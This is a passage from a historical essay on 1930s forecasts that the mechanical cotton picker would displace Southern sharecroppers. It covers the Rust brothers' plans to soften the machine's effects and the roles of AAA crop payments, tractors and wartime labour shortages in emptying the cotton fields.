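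The most optimistic writers pointed to earlier machines. *Cotton Pickers*, a Utah newspaper editorial that drew on the *New York Times*, conceded that the machine would take away some jobs at first. But it argued that nobody would wish to undo Eli Whitney's cotton gin or the combine, which had cut the labour of harvesting and threshing wheat by an estimated 84 percent. It predicted that cheaper cotton would either sell in larger quantities or leave people with money for other goods. It also argued that the tenants were the poorest people in the country, mainly because hand picking was uneconomic, and that the smaller workforce on mechanised farms would earn wages and live much better.

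The comparison with the cotton gin does not support this argument. Removing seeds by hand had limited how much cotton was worth growing, so Whitney's machine greatly increased the demand for pickers, most of them slaves. A picking machine would remove the need for pickers. The combine is a closer parallel, and it had put almost all migrant harvest hands out of work.

The argument about cheaper cotton depends on how much more of it people would buy. Hopkins considered demand per person relatively inelastic, meaning that a lower price would not raise sales by much, and he noted that jobs in cotton also depended on buyers abroad. Ogburn wrote in the *American Journal of Sociology* in November 1937 that farm machines would create a surplus of farmers, and that farming would not expand to take them back as urban industries had. The editorial's argument about income was better. A tractor driver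 on wages would probably live better than a cropper, but this did not help the croppers whom the planter did not hire.

### Other reasons for leaving

Workers were already losing their places in 1935, though no picking machines were in the fields. A. B. Cox of the University of Texas found that agriculture accounted for 520 of 1,053 relief cases in eight Texas counties, and that tenants, croppers and labourers made up 84 percent of the farm cases. He blamed the federal programme that paid growers to plant less. Cotton acreage in Texas had fallen from 17.6 million acres in 1929 to 10.9 million in 1934, which he equated with the loss of 148,000 average cotton farms. Cox also expected rapid mechanisation to displace more people, but at the time he could observe only tractors and smaller plantings.

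H. M. Douty, who wrote a 1937 pamphlet on Southern wages, listed the mechanical picker with the movement of cotton to the Southwest and competition from foreign growers. Neil Clark reversed the argument in *Country Gentleman* in September 1936, claiming that relief work had spoiled farm labourers, so farmers turned to machinery because it was cheaper and better. Employers commonly made this complaint, but it is hard to reconcile with the 40 cents per 100 pounds that pickers in Lowndes County had been getting a year earlier. Clark and Cox both described workers leaving or losing farm jobs for reasons other than the picking machine, so testing the forecast would require separating the machine's effect from these other causes.

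### Nowhere to go

In the middle of the Depression, it seemed obvious that displaced pickers would find no other work. Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* describes the tenant system as close to collapse by 1933. Landlords and merchants could no longer give credit, and many Black sharecroppers and farm labourers had earned less than $100 in cash in 1932. In earlier decades people in that position had gone to the cities, but by then the cities had stopped absorbing them.

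Works Progress Administration (1939) researchers estimated that people made 30 million moves off the land between 1920 and 1936 and 21 million from cities to farms. Many people must have moved more than once, but the figures show how often Americans used farms as a refuge. Displaced pickers would be competing for city jobs with people who had already lost one.

Business recovered from 1933 on, but employment lagged behind production. Fledderus and Van Kleek, who studied the period for the Russell Sage Foundation, recall that many people began to wonder whether science and invention were depriving them of a living, and that they heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more. Ogburn's committee concluded that inventions "create jobs as well as take them away", in a passage quoted in a 1937 *Pathfinder* article that is reproduced in Old Magazine Articles' *Understanding Unemployment*.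 But it also calculated that, because the working population had grown, production would have to rise above its 1929 level just to keep unemployment at its 1929 level. By that reasoning, production would have to rise further still to create jobs for displaced cotton pickers.

Embree told his Atlanta audience that the surplus families faced four alternatives: starvation, permanent relief, new work in the cities, or a reorganisation of farming in the old cotton states. Judging by wages, the cities would attract workers as soon as there were jobs. According to Hopkins, a hired farm hand in the United States earned an average of $46.72 a month without board in the 1920s, compared with about $110 for a factory worker. By 1935–37 the farm wage had fallen to $32.12, while factory pay had recovered much of its loss and stood at about $98. Factory workers now earned three times as much as farm hands,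 up from 2.4 times in the 1920s. Living was cheaper in the country, and farm hands often got extras such as a garden, so the real gap was smaller, but it was widening.

In 1936, farm workers had more to gain from leaving than they had ten years earlier, but fewer places would take them. Forecasters who expected the picker within a few years assumed it would arrive while these conditions lasted, which forecasters who expected it to take a generation had much less reason to assume.

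## Plans to cushion, control or ban the machine, 1935–1940

John and Mack Rust believed the forecasts. In 1936 John told *Time* that if the brothers marketed their machine the way earlier inventors had, it would put 75 percent of workers in the sharecropping districts out of work. "We are not willing that this should happen," he said, and asked how they could prevent it. That August, Henry Goddard Leach wrote in *Forum* that the brothers were refusing to sell the picker commercially until they knew how to protect society from more unemployment, and were asking social scientists for ideas.

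They took up one plan after another, and all of them depended on the company building pickers in quantity, which it never did.

### A union and a cooperative farm

The Southern Tenant Farmers Union was a natural partner for the Rusts. Black and white tenants had founded it in Arkansas in July 1934, when planters who took federal money to grow less cotton were evicting their tenants. Its leaders were socialists, like the Rusts, and the national Socialist leader Norman Thomas supported it. Yelnosky (2023), in *Views from the Co-op*, summarises a 1934 pamphlet in which Thomas argued that picking machines were certain to come and would ruin or rescue sharecroppers, depending on who owned them. He wanted "social control of the machine", by which he meant cooperative farms that would own the land and the machines.

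The Rusts offered the union control over marketing their picker, which presumably meant deciding who got the machines and on what terms. The union had "too slim a purse to accept", according to a *Time* report that Matthews quotes, and the brothers left the offer open. Marketing a farm machine takes money for stock and repairs, and the union's roughly two thousand members were among the poorest farmers in the country. Every machine the union supplied would also have taken picking work from people like them.

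To get round this, Leach suggested that groups of croppers form societies to rent Rust pickers and sell picking services to planters, so that the people the machine replaced would collect its earnings. Those earnings would have been very small. Matthews puts the going rate for hand picking in the late 1930s at barely 60 cents per 100 pounds. At that rate, a machine that picked five bales a day would have brought in $45. Running it for ten hours cost $10, and planters would have wanted $15 to $35 off for the lower grade of machine-picked cotton. That leaves between nothing and $20 a day, before rent on the machine, to share among the 58 or so hand pickers it replaced, each of whom could have earned about 78 cents a day picking by hand.

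The brothers got further with a cooperative farm. In January 1936 they went to a meeting in Memphis where the union had invited Sam Franklin, a Tennessee minister just back from a mission in Japan, to talk about cooperatives. Franklin had visited a Soviet farm the year before and felt that "the machine was becoming a servant of man" there.

That winter C. H. Dibble, a planter in eastern Arkansas, evicted his tenants for joining the union. Yelnosky counts more than fifty families, and the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Cooperative Farming in Mississippi* gives almost a hundred. Many were living in tents in March, when Sherwood Eddy, a Christian socialist who had left the YMCA, bought 2,138 acres at Hillhouse, Mississippi. He named Franklin director of what became the Delta Cooperative Farm, and about thirty families moved in, some of them Dibble's former tenants. In April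 *Time* reported that the Rusts had become trustees and that the members would harvest with the Rust picker. The brothers let the farm use early models free. They also discussed funding more cooperatives with money from picker sales, according to UNC Libraries, which holds the farm's papers.

A cooperative was supposed to make the machine harmless to farm workers by giving them the gains from it. On a plantation, the planter would keep the machine's savings and could dismiss the families he no longer needed. At Hillhouse an elected council assigned the work and paid members by the hour, so it could move people from picking to the sawmill, the dairy or the vegetable garden, and the members would still own the crop. According to Time's *Farmers*, half the net return on the crop was to go toward paying off the land, and members would divide the other half based on the quality and quantity of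 their work.

Weeding gave the farm more trouble than picking. In May 1937 heavy rain brought up so many weeds that the men hoed all day and again after dinner until midnight. Several women refused to chop cotton for an advance of 66 cents a day, and three of them went to work for a neighbouring planter for a dollar. The Rust picker could not chop cotton. The farm was also a poor place to use the machine. Members produced 152 bales in the first year, and if these came from the 400 acres that *Time* reported in cotton, the yield was under two fifths of a bale an acre, little better than the national average. At that yield the machine's running cost alone would have been about $10 a bale.

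The trustees reported that families averaged $327.53 in cash in the first year, plus $122.29 in certificates for building work. The economist T. J. Woofter thought they had made only "slightly more" than neighbouring croppers, whose average he put at $122. William Amberson, a physiology professor and one of the trustees, complained that donations were hiding a loss, and the Mississippi Department of Archives and History agrees that the farm never made an operating profit.

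Most of the union's members had not asked for a cooperative either. When the leaders surveyed them in 1935, 275 of the 479 members who gave usable replies ranked a home of their own on a twenty-year mortgage first, and only 77 ranked a cooperative first. H. L. Mitchell, one of the union's founders, later wrote that 318 members had made cooperatives their second choice, but in the tally that Yelnosky found, 318 members had chosen long leases from the government second. As members left for the army or war work, the farm did not replace them, and the trustees sold it in 1942.

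### Leases with conditions

In September 1936 *Business Week* reported that the Rust brothers intended to sell their pickers only to the Soviet Union. Planters would have to lease them and agree to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours, give up child labour and allow collective bargaining. If a planter broke this agreement, the Rusts, who would still own the machine, would take it back. They expected to have four machines at work that autumn on Clover Hills, a Mississippi plantation that already used motors.

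Robert Straus, who described the plan in *Harper's* the same month, argued that strict terms would make planters look for a rival machine that came without them, so the brothers might lose their market and protect nobody. Mildred Barnwell argued in *Textile World* that no other industry had given up modern equipment for the sake of hand labour, and that cotton farmers could not afford to be the first.

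The costs at Stoneville support Straus. Hand picking at 60 cents per 100 pounds cost $9 a bale. The Rust machine cost between $6.75 and $10.75 a bale on some of the best land in the South, including the loss of grade but not the rent. Leasing one could therefore save a planter at most $2.25 a bale. Work before the harvest took 60 to 65 hours an acre. On land that yielded a bale an acre, a minimum wage only four cents an hour above the usual pay would have cost him about $2.50 a bale, more than the machine could save. Higher picking wages would have increased the machine's savings and left more money to cover the conditions, but they would have increased the savings from a machine without conditions by the same amount.

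Other inventors were already working on cotton pickers. A. R. Nisbet tested one near Plainview, Texas, in the 1936 season that reportedly ran at eight miles an hour and got 90 percent of the cotton. L. C. Stukenborg, whose earlier machine Wegerly had promoted in 1920, said in January 1937 that his new one could sell for about $350 and would let a man pick three to five times as much as he could by hand. These claims came from the inventors or their supporters, and neither machine changed the harvest. The Rusts' serious rival was International Harvester, which was testing pickers in Arizona and had no social programme. The Rusts' patents on a smooth wet spindle would not have stopped it from using barbed spindles.

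Planters could also mechanise other jobs without dealing with the Rusts. About 1938, according to Time's *Business*, the Dixie Cultivator Corporation of Dallas was selling so many mechanical cotton choppers that it could not promise new customers delivery before the following July.

A planter could have kept every promise and still evicted his croppers. The conditions covered only the people who worked on the plantation after the machine came, perhaps a tractor driver and some hoe hands, and not the families who had left. A minimum wage would have given the planter another reason to keep fewer workers. The brothers came to think the plan was unworkable, and *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers* (Science News, December 1937) reported that they had changed it.

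### Help from governments

A law, unlike a lease, would have bound International Harvester as well as the Rusts. John Rust told the *Arkansas Gazette* that he wanted the state and federal governments to help introduce the picker "in a socialized manner". Under his plan, part of the profits would pay for social insurance for the aged and disabled, while the South built up rural industries and grew other crops so that displaced pickers would have work.

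He also wanted the International Labour Office, the League of Nations body that drafted labour standards for governments to adopt, to keep any country, including the United States, from using the picker for national advantage. The reasoning was sound, since cotton sold on a world market and cheap machine picking in one country would put pressure on growers everywhere else. But the office could only propose rules, which governments were free to ignore.

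According to *Survey Graphic*, the brothers discussed the picker with the Department of Agriculture. Nothing came of the discussions. In 1936 officials were being asked to plan for the machine when only ten existed, and in public Secretary Wallace did no more than call for serious thinking.

By then the Soviet Union had two of the ten machines, and John had gone to show farmers near Tashkent, in Soviet Central Asia, how to use them. The brothers asked for no lease there, presumably because they trusted a socialist government to find other work for the hand pickers. John told the Associated Press that Soviet farmers were far better off than farmers in the South, but his opinion is weak evidence because he was a socialist visiting a customer. The sale also weakened his case for international control, because the Soviet government had accepted no conditions on the machines' use.

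### Social insurance without farm workers

The Social Security Act of 1935 created federally run old-age benefits and encouraged the states to set up unemployment insurance, but farm work did not count toward either, so the people the Rusts were worried about were not covered. A sharecropper who lost his place to a machine could draw no unemployment pay, and his years of growing cotton earned him no pension.

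Arthur Altmeyer of the Social Security Board pointed out, however, that farm people who worked in canneries or factories in the slack season could earn some rights under both schemes. The Act also gave the states money for needy people, whatever work they had done, but a healthy picker of forty did not qualify. Altmeyer estimated that about 1,823,700 people were receiving this assistance, of whom 1,349,600 were old and most of the rest were dependent children.

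Howard Kester, a preacher who worked for the Southern Tenant Farmers Union, asked a Senate committee in April 1936 to extend social insurance to farm labourers and sharecroppers. The American Federation of Labor called for including farm workers the following year. Congress did not begin to include them in the old-age scheme until the 1950s.

The economic historian Alston and a co-author argue that Southern legislators resisted such programmes because they wanted farm labour to stay cheap and dependent. A family that relied on its landlord for help in old age or sickness worked more loyally and cost him less to supervise, and public insurance would have replaced that help. This explanation fits the planters' interests, but it cannot be the only one. Karl Pribram, who compared American and European schemes in the *International Labour Review* in 1937, noted that social insurance laws seldom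 covered farm labour, and the American Federation of Labor itself acknowledged that covering it would be hard to administer.

If Alston is right, John Rust's plan for social insurance had little chance in Congress while cotton still needed hand labour. Southern members would have had less reason to oppose it once machines picked the crop, but that would have been too late to help the pickers.

### Calls to ban the picker

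Some Southerners wanted to stop the machine altogether. The *Jackson Daily News* said that it should be driven out of the fields and sunk in the Mississippi River, "together with its plans and specifications". The paper estimated that one machine would do the work of at least a dozen hand pickers, far below John Rust's figure of 50 to 100.

Matthews writes that Edward Crump, the Democratic boss of Memphis, urged Tennessee to ban cotton-picking machines. According to Time in September 1936, Crump only predicted that the state could pass a law against the picker. The magazine added that Tennessee still had its laws against teaching evolution. No state banned the machine.

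A state ban would have had the same problem as the lease. Tennessee growers would have had to sell hand-picked cotton while machine-picked cotton from Mississippi and Texas pushed the price down. The ban would have saved picking jobs only until those growers gave up cotton. A national ban would not have covered foreign growers, including the Soviet farms that already had two Rust machines. Sinking the plans would not have worked either, since the Patent Office had issued some 820 patents on cotton pickers by 1936 and anyone could read them.

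Few people outside the South took the idea of a ban seriously. H. R. Tolley, who ran the AAA, the agency that paid farmers to plant less, wrote in *Rural America* in October 1937 that hardly anyone wanted to block mechanical progress completely, but he thought it fair to ask what would happen if the picking machine came into general use. His answer was to keep the whole economy in balance, a general goal that included no specific plan for cotton pickers.

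### The Rust Foundation

With the lease plan gone, the brothers fell back on an idea they had been discussing since at least 1936, when *Nation's Business* described a non-profit educational institution funded by the picker's profits. They announced the Rust Foundation in August 1938. A cable from Memphis, printed in New Zealand as the Manawatu Standard's *American Invention* (1938), described their machine as likely to cause more technological unemployment than any other single-purpose invention. The brothers hoped that, through the Foundation, the machine would help displaced workers rather than harm them.

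The Foundation was to receive all the patents and all the stock of the company that made the pickers. The company's earnings would go to relief and retraining for sharecroppers and farm labourers who had lost their work, and to research on poverty and unemployment. The articles of incorporation also committed the Foundation to defending civil liberties. Nobody in the Foundation or the company, including the Rusts, could earn more than ten times as much as the lowest-paid employee. If that employee had made the average factory wage of the time, about $98 a month, the brothers could each have earned just under $12,000 a year.

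The plan avoided the lease's main weakness because it required no promises from planters. A planter would buy the machine on ordinary terms, and the Foundation would spend the profit on the workers he no longer needed. But the Foundation could help only after the company had made money, and only in proportion to its profit. A rival that sold more machines would displace more workers without contributing anything to help them.

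John Rust did not think it would be enough. In 1936, two years before the announcement, he told the *Daily Worker*, the Communist newspaper, that cooperatives helped a few families and taught people that cooperative production was possible, but could not do much under capitalism. He called cooperatives and the Foundation's help "mere drops in the bucket" compared with the misery that displacement would cause. He may have put it strongly for a Communist readership, but he was right that the help was small compared with the problem.

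At the wages of the late 1930s, a planter could expect the machine to save at most $2.25 a bale. If it had picked the entire crop of ten million bales and the Foundation had collected all the savings, the Foundation would have had $22.5 million a year. Wallace's informant expected the picker to displace more than half a million tenant families. Giving each of them the $122 that Woofter thought a Delta cropper family made in a year would have cost over $61 million.

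Matthews notes that the Foundation never came to own the invention. The company already had outside stockholders, so the brothers could not give all the stock away, and investors had little reason to put new money into a business whose profits were meant for sharecroppers.

### The company fails

The Rust company had promised 500 pickers for the 1937 harvest. That October *Business Week* reported that the brothers had a self-propelled, two-row picker at work, but they were still building machines a few at a time. They planned six for 1939, one for a buyer in Australia and five for use around Memphis, but did not finish them in time for the harvest. One picked some cotton late in the season and showed serious faults.

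They were better at getting attention. In the same year, Mack showed a picker to Eleanor Roosevelt at Arthurdale, West Virginia, a homestead settlement she had helped start.

The machine's picking mechanism did not last. The historian Donald Holley, whom Matthews quotes, thinks John Rust was too perfectionist and should have put the machine into production. Rust believed the design itself was wrong and stronger materials would not fix it. He was probably right to hold the machine back. A planter whose machine broke down in October would have had to find hand pickers when everyone else wanted them too, and would have told his neighbours about the breakdown.

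The Rust brothers could build prototypes, but producing thousands of machines took the resources of a large company, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. It also reports that International Harvester spent $5.25 million over two decades on its picker. The Rusts' early backers whose contributions are known had put in about $30,000.

Their social plans made it harder to raise more money. A company that sells a machine gets its money back at once, while one that leases it has to wait several seasons for the rent. The Foundation offered investors even less. Still, these plans probably did not decide the outcome, because the picker wore out too quickly to sell, and hand picking was so cheap, at 60 cents per 100 pounds, that few planters would have gained much from a better machine. Matthews, who tells the story as a lesson for today's AI companies, puts more weight on the brothers' failure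 to compete.

The company ran out of money around 1940. Mississippi State University's *Rust Cotton Picker Company, 1935* lists letters to its stockholders as late as 1941, and according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the firm was still slipping into bankruptcy when International Harvester announced its own picker in 1942. The brothers sold their shop equipment. They and their wives took other jobs, and the two couples shared a tiny apartment for a long time. Mack eventually moved to Arizona.

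The bankruptcy left the Foundation with no income to give away. In 1944, after John had redesigned the picker and found a manufacturer to back him, Time reported that he was still determined to set up a foundation out of his earnings to help cotton hands displaced by the machine. This suggests that the one he had announced six years earlier existed only on paper. His later licences made him rich. He repaid his lenders and endowed scholarships at colleges in Arkansas and Mississippi, but never set up the fund for displaced sharecroppers.

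## How workers left the cotton fields before the machine came, 1933–1948

When the Rust company ran out of money around 1940, hand pickers were still harvesting almost the whole Southern crop. But the number of sharecropper families had already fallen by almost a third in ten years, according to Myrdal. The 1930 census counted 776,000 of them, so about a quarter of a million had lost their places without the machine. That was about half the number of tenant families that Wallace's informant had expected the picker to displace in 1936, which was over half a million.

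The change was greatest where plantations were largest. Matthews reports that tenants of all kinds farmed 81.9 percent of the cropland in the Mississippi Delta in 1930 and 58.2 percent in 1940. Planters worked most of the rest with hired hands.

### Payments for idle land

In 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) began paying farmers to grow less cotton. The programme's designers expected a smaller crop to bring in more money, because mills bought nearly as much cotton at a high price as at a low one. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley 1983) cites an estimate by the economist Henry Schultz for 1914–29, which implies that a 10 percent rise in price cut sales by only about 1.2 percent.

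The 1933 crop was already in the ground, so the AAA paid farmers about $179 million, or $17 an acre, to plough up 10.5 million acres. For the next two crops it rented land instead, at 3½ cents for each pound of lint that an unplanted acre had yielded on average in the past, plus a smaller "parity" benefit, according to Time's *Cotton Cut Canvass*. An acre that had yielded a third of a bale earned about $5.80 in rent without any labour, and an acre of the best Delta land about $17.50. At 116 hours of work an acre, leaving fifteen acres idle eliminated 1,740 hours of work, or 29 sixty-hour weeks for one person.

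In the contract, planters promised to "endeavor in good faith" to cut their acreage with as little disturbance as possible and to keep the normal number of tenants. Tenants could live in their houses rent free, gather firewood, and grow food on the idle land unless they became a nuisance. Failure to try is hard to prove, and Alger Hiss, then a lawyer at the AAA, protested that nobody could enforce the wording. His colleagues overruled him. Officials who pressed the tenants' case soon lost their jobs after Southern Democrats objected.

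County committees handled local enforcement. They were almost entirely white, and landowners held more than their share of the seats. In the first years, tenants complained that landlords kept cheques meant for them, and Myrdal notes that even these committees upheld many of the complaints. Black farmers voted in the AAA's referendums on crop quotas but seldom for committee members.

The journalist Lewis (1935), in *Black Cotton Farmers and the AAA*, thought the programme's design caused more of the trouble than the prejudice of the people running it. The programme paid farms, so the money reached families who owned their land and did their own work. On a plantation, it went to whoever controlled the farm, and hired labourers had no claim to any of it.

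A cropper had a claim to part of the subsidy only while he remained a cropper. Paul Taylor, a Berkeley economist, studied the effects in the field and published his findings as *Power farming and labor displacement in cotton belt, 1937* (1938). In a passage that Myrdal quotes at second hand, Taylor pointed out that a landlord who replaced croppers with machines could double his share of the subsidy. Under the later rules, a cropper received about half of the payment, in line with his half of the crop. If the planter hired a wage hand to work the same plot, he kept the whole payment.

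Those later rules were supposed to help tenants. In a sample of about 3,000 plantation families, the average AAA payment per family rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, almost a tenth of their cash income that year. At the 1937 rate, a planter with forty families passed on $1,080 a year that he could have kept by putting everyone on wages. Most of the decline in croppers and tenants came after 1935, and Myrdal thought this incentive might be the main reason.

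Twenty-seven dollars would have paid for only about a month of hired labour at a dollar a day. A planter who expected to be short of pickers in October would have been foolish to lose a family for that amount, so the payments could lead planters to let families go only if they were confident of finding pickers elsewhere.

### How much of the loss was due to the AAA

Contemporaries disagreed about this from the start. An article in *The Nation*, reproduced in the blog post *Feb. 13, 1934* (2014), attributed about a third of rural unemployment in the cotton belt to the reduction programme. Its writers were hostile to the programme, and the surviving passage does not explain the estimate. They also pointed out that some 40 percent of the labour force had moved at the end of every year for half a century, so a family that lost one place had usually found another. Now that every planter was cutting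 acreage at once, there were hardly any other places to find.

Myrdal blamed farm policy for the decline in Black tenants because their number fell only a little before 1935, when the Depression was at its worst, and much faster afterwards. He conceded that without the AAA, cotton would have stayed so cheap that growers would eventually have cut jobs anyway, and that its payments raised the incomes of the tenants who kept their places.

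Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South*, thought that historians had relied on thin evidence when they blamed the AAA for displacement. Using statistical tests, they found that it did displace croppers of both races, and Black managing tenants as well, although evicting them broke the contract. According to Matthews, they estimated that 10 percent more in AAA payments led to 1.4 to 1.9 percent fewer sharecroppers. At that rate, doubling the payments would have reduced the number of croppers by 9 to 12 percent, well short of the actual decline of almost a third.

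Whatley attributed more of the loss to the AAA. He studied 23 plantation counties in Mississippi, Arkansas and Louisiana and estimated how many tenants landlords would have dismissed if they cared only about their income under the AAA's rules. His estimate was close to the number who actually left. He acknowledged that his assumption overstated the loss, because some landlords kept their tenants and shared the money. But he had also left out the effect of unemployment on the cost of hiring pickers, which would have led to more evictions, and he supposed that the two errors had cancelled out.

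The two results conflict less than they seem to. An estimate based on differences in payments can miss effects that occurred everywhere at once, such as pickers losing work as land was idled across the South. The AAA was probably the largest single cause of the decline in the Delta before 1940, but its effect depended on unemployment.

Some tenants who lost their plots stayed on the farm as wage workers. The sociologist Arthur Raper, who did field studies in Georgia, wrote in 1936 that planters were forcing many tenants off the land and reducing many others from croppers to wage hands. Mississippi researchers described "combination cropper-wage families", who worked a smaller plot on shares and hired out for the rest of their time. A cropper who became a wage hand was no longer counted as a cropper, so the quarter of a million includes people who were still working in the cotton fields in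 1940, usually on worse terms.

### Tractors and the harvest

Tractors came into use before the mechanical picker, the reverse of what informed observers had expected. In the 1920s they thought croppers and mules would remain until someone perfected a picker, because planters needed the croppers' families for the harvest. In 1935 Lewis still thought the picker would come first and make it worthwhile to use machinery for the earlier jobs. Whatley argues that the Depression and the AAA filled the towns with people who needed work, so planters no longer had to house pickers all year. Tractors then became worth buying, and some planters paid for them with AAA money. Tractors also left fewer hands to supervise, which removed one of the old objections to wage labour.

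According to notes filed with photographs at the Oakland Museum of California, one man on a tractor with four-row equipment could do the work of eight men and eight mules using the oldest methods. The notes describe the new methods as still "spotty" in the Delta, but the people they had displaced were already living in the towns. During the hoeing season, a thousand of them rode trucks from Memphis to work in Arkansas every day.

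Tractors were still scarce in most of the South, as figures that Myrdal took from the census show.

| Tractors on farms | 1930 | 1940 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and West | 774,000 | 1,296,000 | 67% |
| Texas and Oklahoma | 63,000 | 144,000 | 129% |
| Rest of the South | 83,000 | 127,000 | 53% |

Hopkins, describing all the main crops across the whole country, called mechanisation the strongest single influence on how much labour American farms needed. Myrdal wrote of Southern cotton that mechanisation had so far "not been important". Both can be right, because the South outside Texas and Oklahoma had most of the croppers and less than a tenth of the tractors.

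Tractors displaced farm workers most heavily on the flat land of the Southwest. In 1939 the magazine New International quoted two citizens of Hall County, Texas, who said landlords there had told 420 tenant farmers to leave because the landlords wanted to farm all their land with tractors. At five to a family, that was 2,100 people, some of whom had lived on the same farm for 18 years. The magazine was Trotskyist and had chosen a striking case, but the census also shows a decline in the farm population. Between 1930 and 1940, the white farm population of Texas fell by 7 percent and the Black farm population by 13 percent. In Oklahoma, the white farm population fell by 6 percent and the Black farm population by 27 percent, partly because of drought.

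Displaced families had few places to go. *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (Boone and Wilse-Samson, 2023) compares US counties with many tractors to those with few. Because such counties also differ in other ways, the paper uses the steepness of the land, which affects how well machines work but is unrelated to the Depression. During the Depression, flat counties lost people and farm jobs relative to rugged ones, and many of those who left turned to subsistence farming on poorer land. Steepness made no such difference in better times, when displaced workers could move to city jobs.

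Their study covers the whole country, and in the Cotton Belt the flattest counties were often plantation counties with large AAA payments, so it cannot separate the two causes there. It confirms one of the gloomier assumptions of 1936, that people forced off the land would find nowhere better. It also contradicts the popular forecast, made in *Christian Century*, that an army of Black drifters would head north. Most Black Southerners who moved in the 1930s stayed in the South, and by the late 1930s more Black people were moving into the region than out of it.

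### Why planters still needed pickers

A tractor could plough, plant and cultivate, but could not chop or pick. Myrdal cites a calculation by E. L. Langsford and B. H. Thibodeaux of the Department of Agriculture for Delta plantations with 750 acres of crops. Such a plantation needed 40 families with mules and one-row equipment, but 24 with four-row tractors, or 40 percent fewer.

The harvest probably explains why the number of families did not fall further. At 50-odd hours an acre, picking 750 acres of cotton would take about 39,000 hours, or 54 people working sixty hours a week for twelve weeks. Twenty-four families with two or three pickers each could just manage it. Some of the land grew corn and hay, so the plantation needed somewhat fewer pickers. The sociologist Horace Hamilton noted in 1939 that the figures were based on the planter keeping some families mainly to hoe and pick. If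 Delta planters relied on travelling pickers, as growers in parts of Texas did, they could manage with fewer than 24 families.

Hamilton knew of many cases in which trucks had brought pickers from Texas to Mississippi, and a welfare official in Clarksdale, in the Delta, said in 1940 that many of these travelling workers were Mexican. Other pickers came from nearby towns. The Farm Security Administration photograph *African American cotton plantation worker, hired as a day laborer* (1939) was taken during the 1939 harvest on a plantation at Benoit, Mississippi, where day labourers from Greenville were earning 75 cents for every 100 pounds they picked.

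Day labourers cost planters less than croppers did because planters owed them nothing in July or January, but they were also freer to leave. A cropper who left before the harvest gave up his share of the crop, and many croppers were in debt to their landlords, while a picker from Greenville could take a better job the day it appeared. Planters gained from hiring by the day as long as there were no better jobs.

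### The war empties the farms

From 1940 the army and the war factories needed workers, and the American farm population fell from 30 million in 1940 to 25 million in 1945 (Johnson 1949, *Changes in American Farming*). Sherman Johnson, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, wrote that the departures corrected a long-standing surplus of workers in districts of small farms but caused a shortage in most commercial farming districts.

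Ducoff (1945), in *Wages of Agricultural Labor in the United States*, called the exodus a natural result of the hard years before it. A few years earlier, he recalled, farmers could hire plenty of hands "at almost any wage". Now they had to bid against factories and one another. The government tried to keep workers on the land by deferring some from the draft and restricting moves to other industries, and it brought in workers from abroad. It also set ceilings on farm wages for some crops and districts where bidding threatened the harvest. Some people argued that high wages were holding back production. Others replied that even more workers would have left without the raises. The second view is more convincing because farm wages had to compete with factory wages.

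USDA's *Farm Wage Rates, Farm Employment, and Related Data* (1943) shows the average farm wage without board rising 53 percent in two years, from $36.68 a month in 1940 to $56.07 in 1942. Picking rates eventually rose much further. In Mississippi the rate went from about 57 cents per 100 pounds in 1940 to about $2.80 in 1948. The 1940 figure fits the other evidence, including Matthews's estimate of barely 60 cents for the late 1930s and the 75 cents at Benoit. The 1948 figure is harder to corroborate, and if it is right, most of the increase came after 1942. Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent between 1940 and 1948, so by these figures the rate almost tripled in real terms.

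Someone who picked 130 pounds a day would have earned 74 cents in 1940 and $3.64 in 1948. The planter's cost of having a bale picked by hand rose from $8.55 to $42. The Rust machine of 1936 had hardly been worth using at the lower cost, even on the best land, but at the higher cost a machine that worked could save a great deal of money.

Planters also grew less cotton, which reduced the number of pickers they needed. Federal acreage limits lapsed after 1942, but according to USDA, acreage kept falling during the war and recovered slowly to 28.3 million acres by 1949. Farmers moved land into peanuts, soybeans and other crops that the war had made profitable. Picking rates rose anyway, so the supply of pickers must have fallen faster than the demand.

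Because of the war, the assumption that had made the 1936 forecasts so frightening, that displaced pickers would have nowhere to go, no longer held. Millions of people found other jobs before the machine was available, and their absence made it worth buying. Economists still disagree about how far this pattern continued once the machines were on sale.

### The forecasts of the 1940s

*An American Dilemma*, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in America, appeared in 1944, but most of its evidence on farming dated from before the war. Myrdal explained displacement differently from the journalists of 1936. He judged the combination of world cotton markets and federal farm policy to be the worst calamity to have struck rural Black Southerners, worse than the boll weevil or soil erosion, and he gave the picker much less weight. He wrote that it "eventually may be perfected" and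 thought a mechanical chopper was perhaps nearer.

Myrdal still expected machines to do great harm, because the South had so few of them. He thought Black workers would suffer most, because they depended more on cotton and employers would give the driving jobs to white men, although some planters said that croppers who kept second-hand Fords running had become good mechanics. In 1930, Black and other non-white tenants nationwide used only 2,000 tractors. Myrdal expected Black workers to become seasonal labourers, and then to lose that work too if machines took over chopping and picking.

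One estimate in his notes was that growers would need half a million fewer pickers during the season if machines harvested half of the 10 million acres in the Delta, the Gulf Coast prairie and the Texas blacklands. That is ten acres, or a little over 500 hours of work, per picker, which agrees with Hopkins's figures for the harvest. The estimate was much more careful than the claim of "millions" because it depended on a stated acreage and was for seasonal jobs, not families.

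Myrdal explained the causes better than the earlier forecasters. He identified the AAA as a reason for eviction when, he complained, the average citizen did not know that government policy caused part of the distress. Even the official studies of Southern tenancy had paid little attention to the fall in the number of tenants, partly because the statistics were not yet conclusive and partly, he suspected, because officials were defending farm relief against its critics. Langsford and Thibodeaux's calculation has also held up fairly well. They expected tractors to reduce the number of families on a Delta plantation by 40 percent, and the tenants' share of Delta cropland had already fallen by 29 percent between 1930 and 1940.

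Myrdal's "eventually" was a safer forecast of timing but not much more useful, because it could not be wrong. He also underestimated the war's effect, calling the boom "temporary relief". He argued that if farm workers won higher pay, planters would buy machines and the surplus population would become openly unemployed. The link between wages and machines was a good forecast, but he expected unions or the government to force wages up while there were still too many workers. Wages instead rose because there were too few workers, and picking rates in Mississippi were higher three years after the war than before it.

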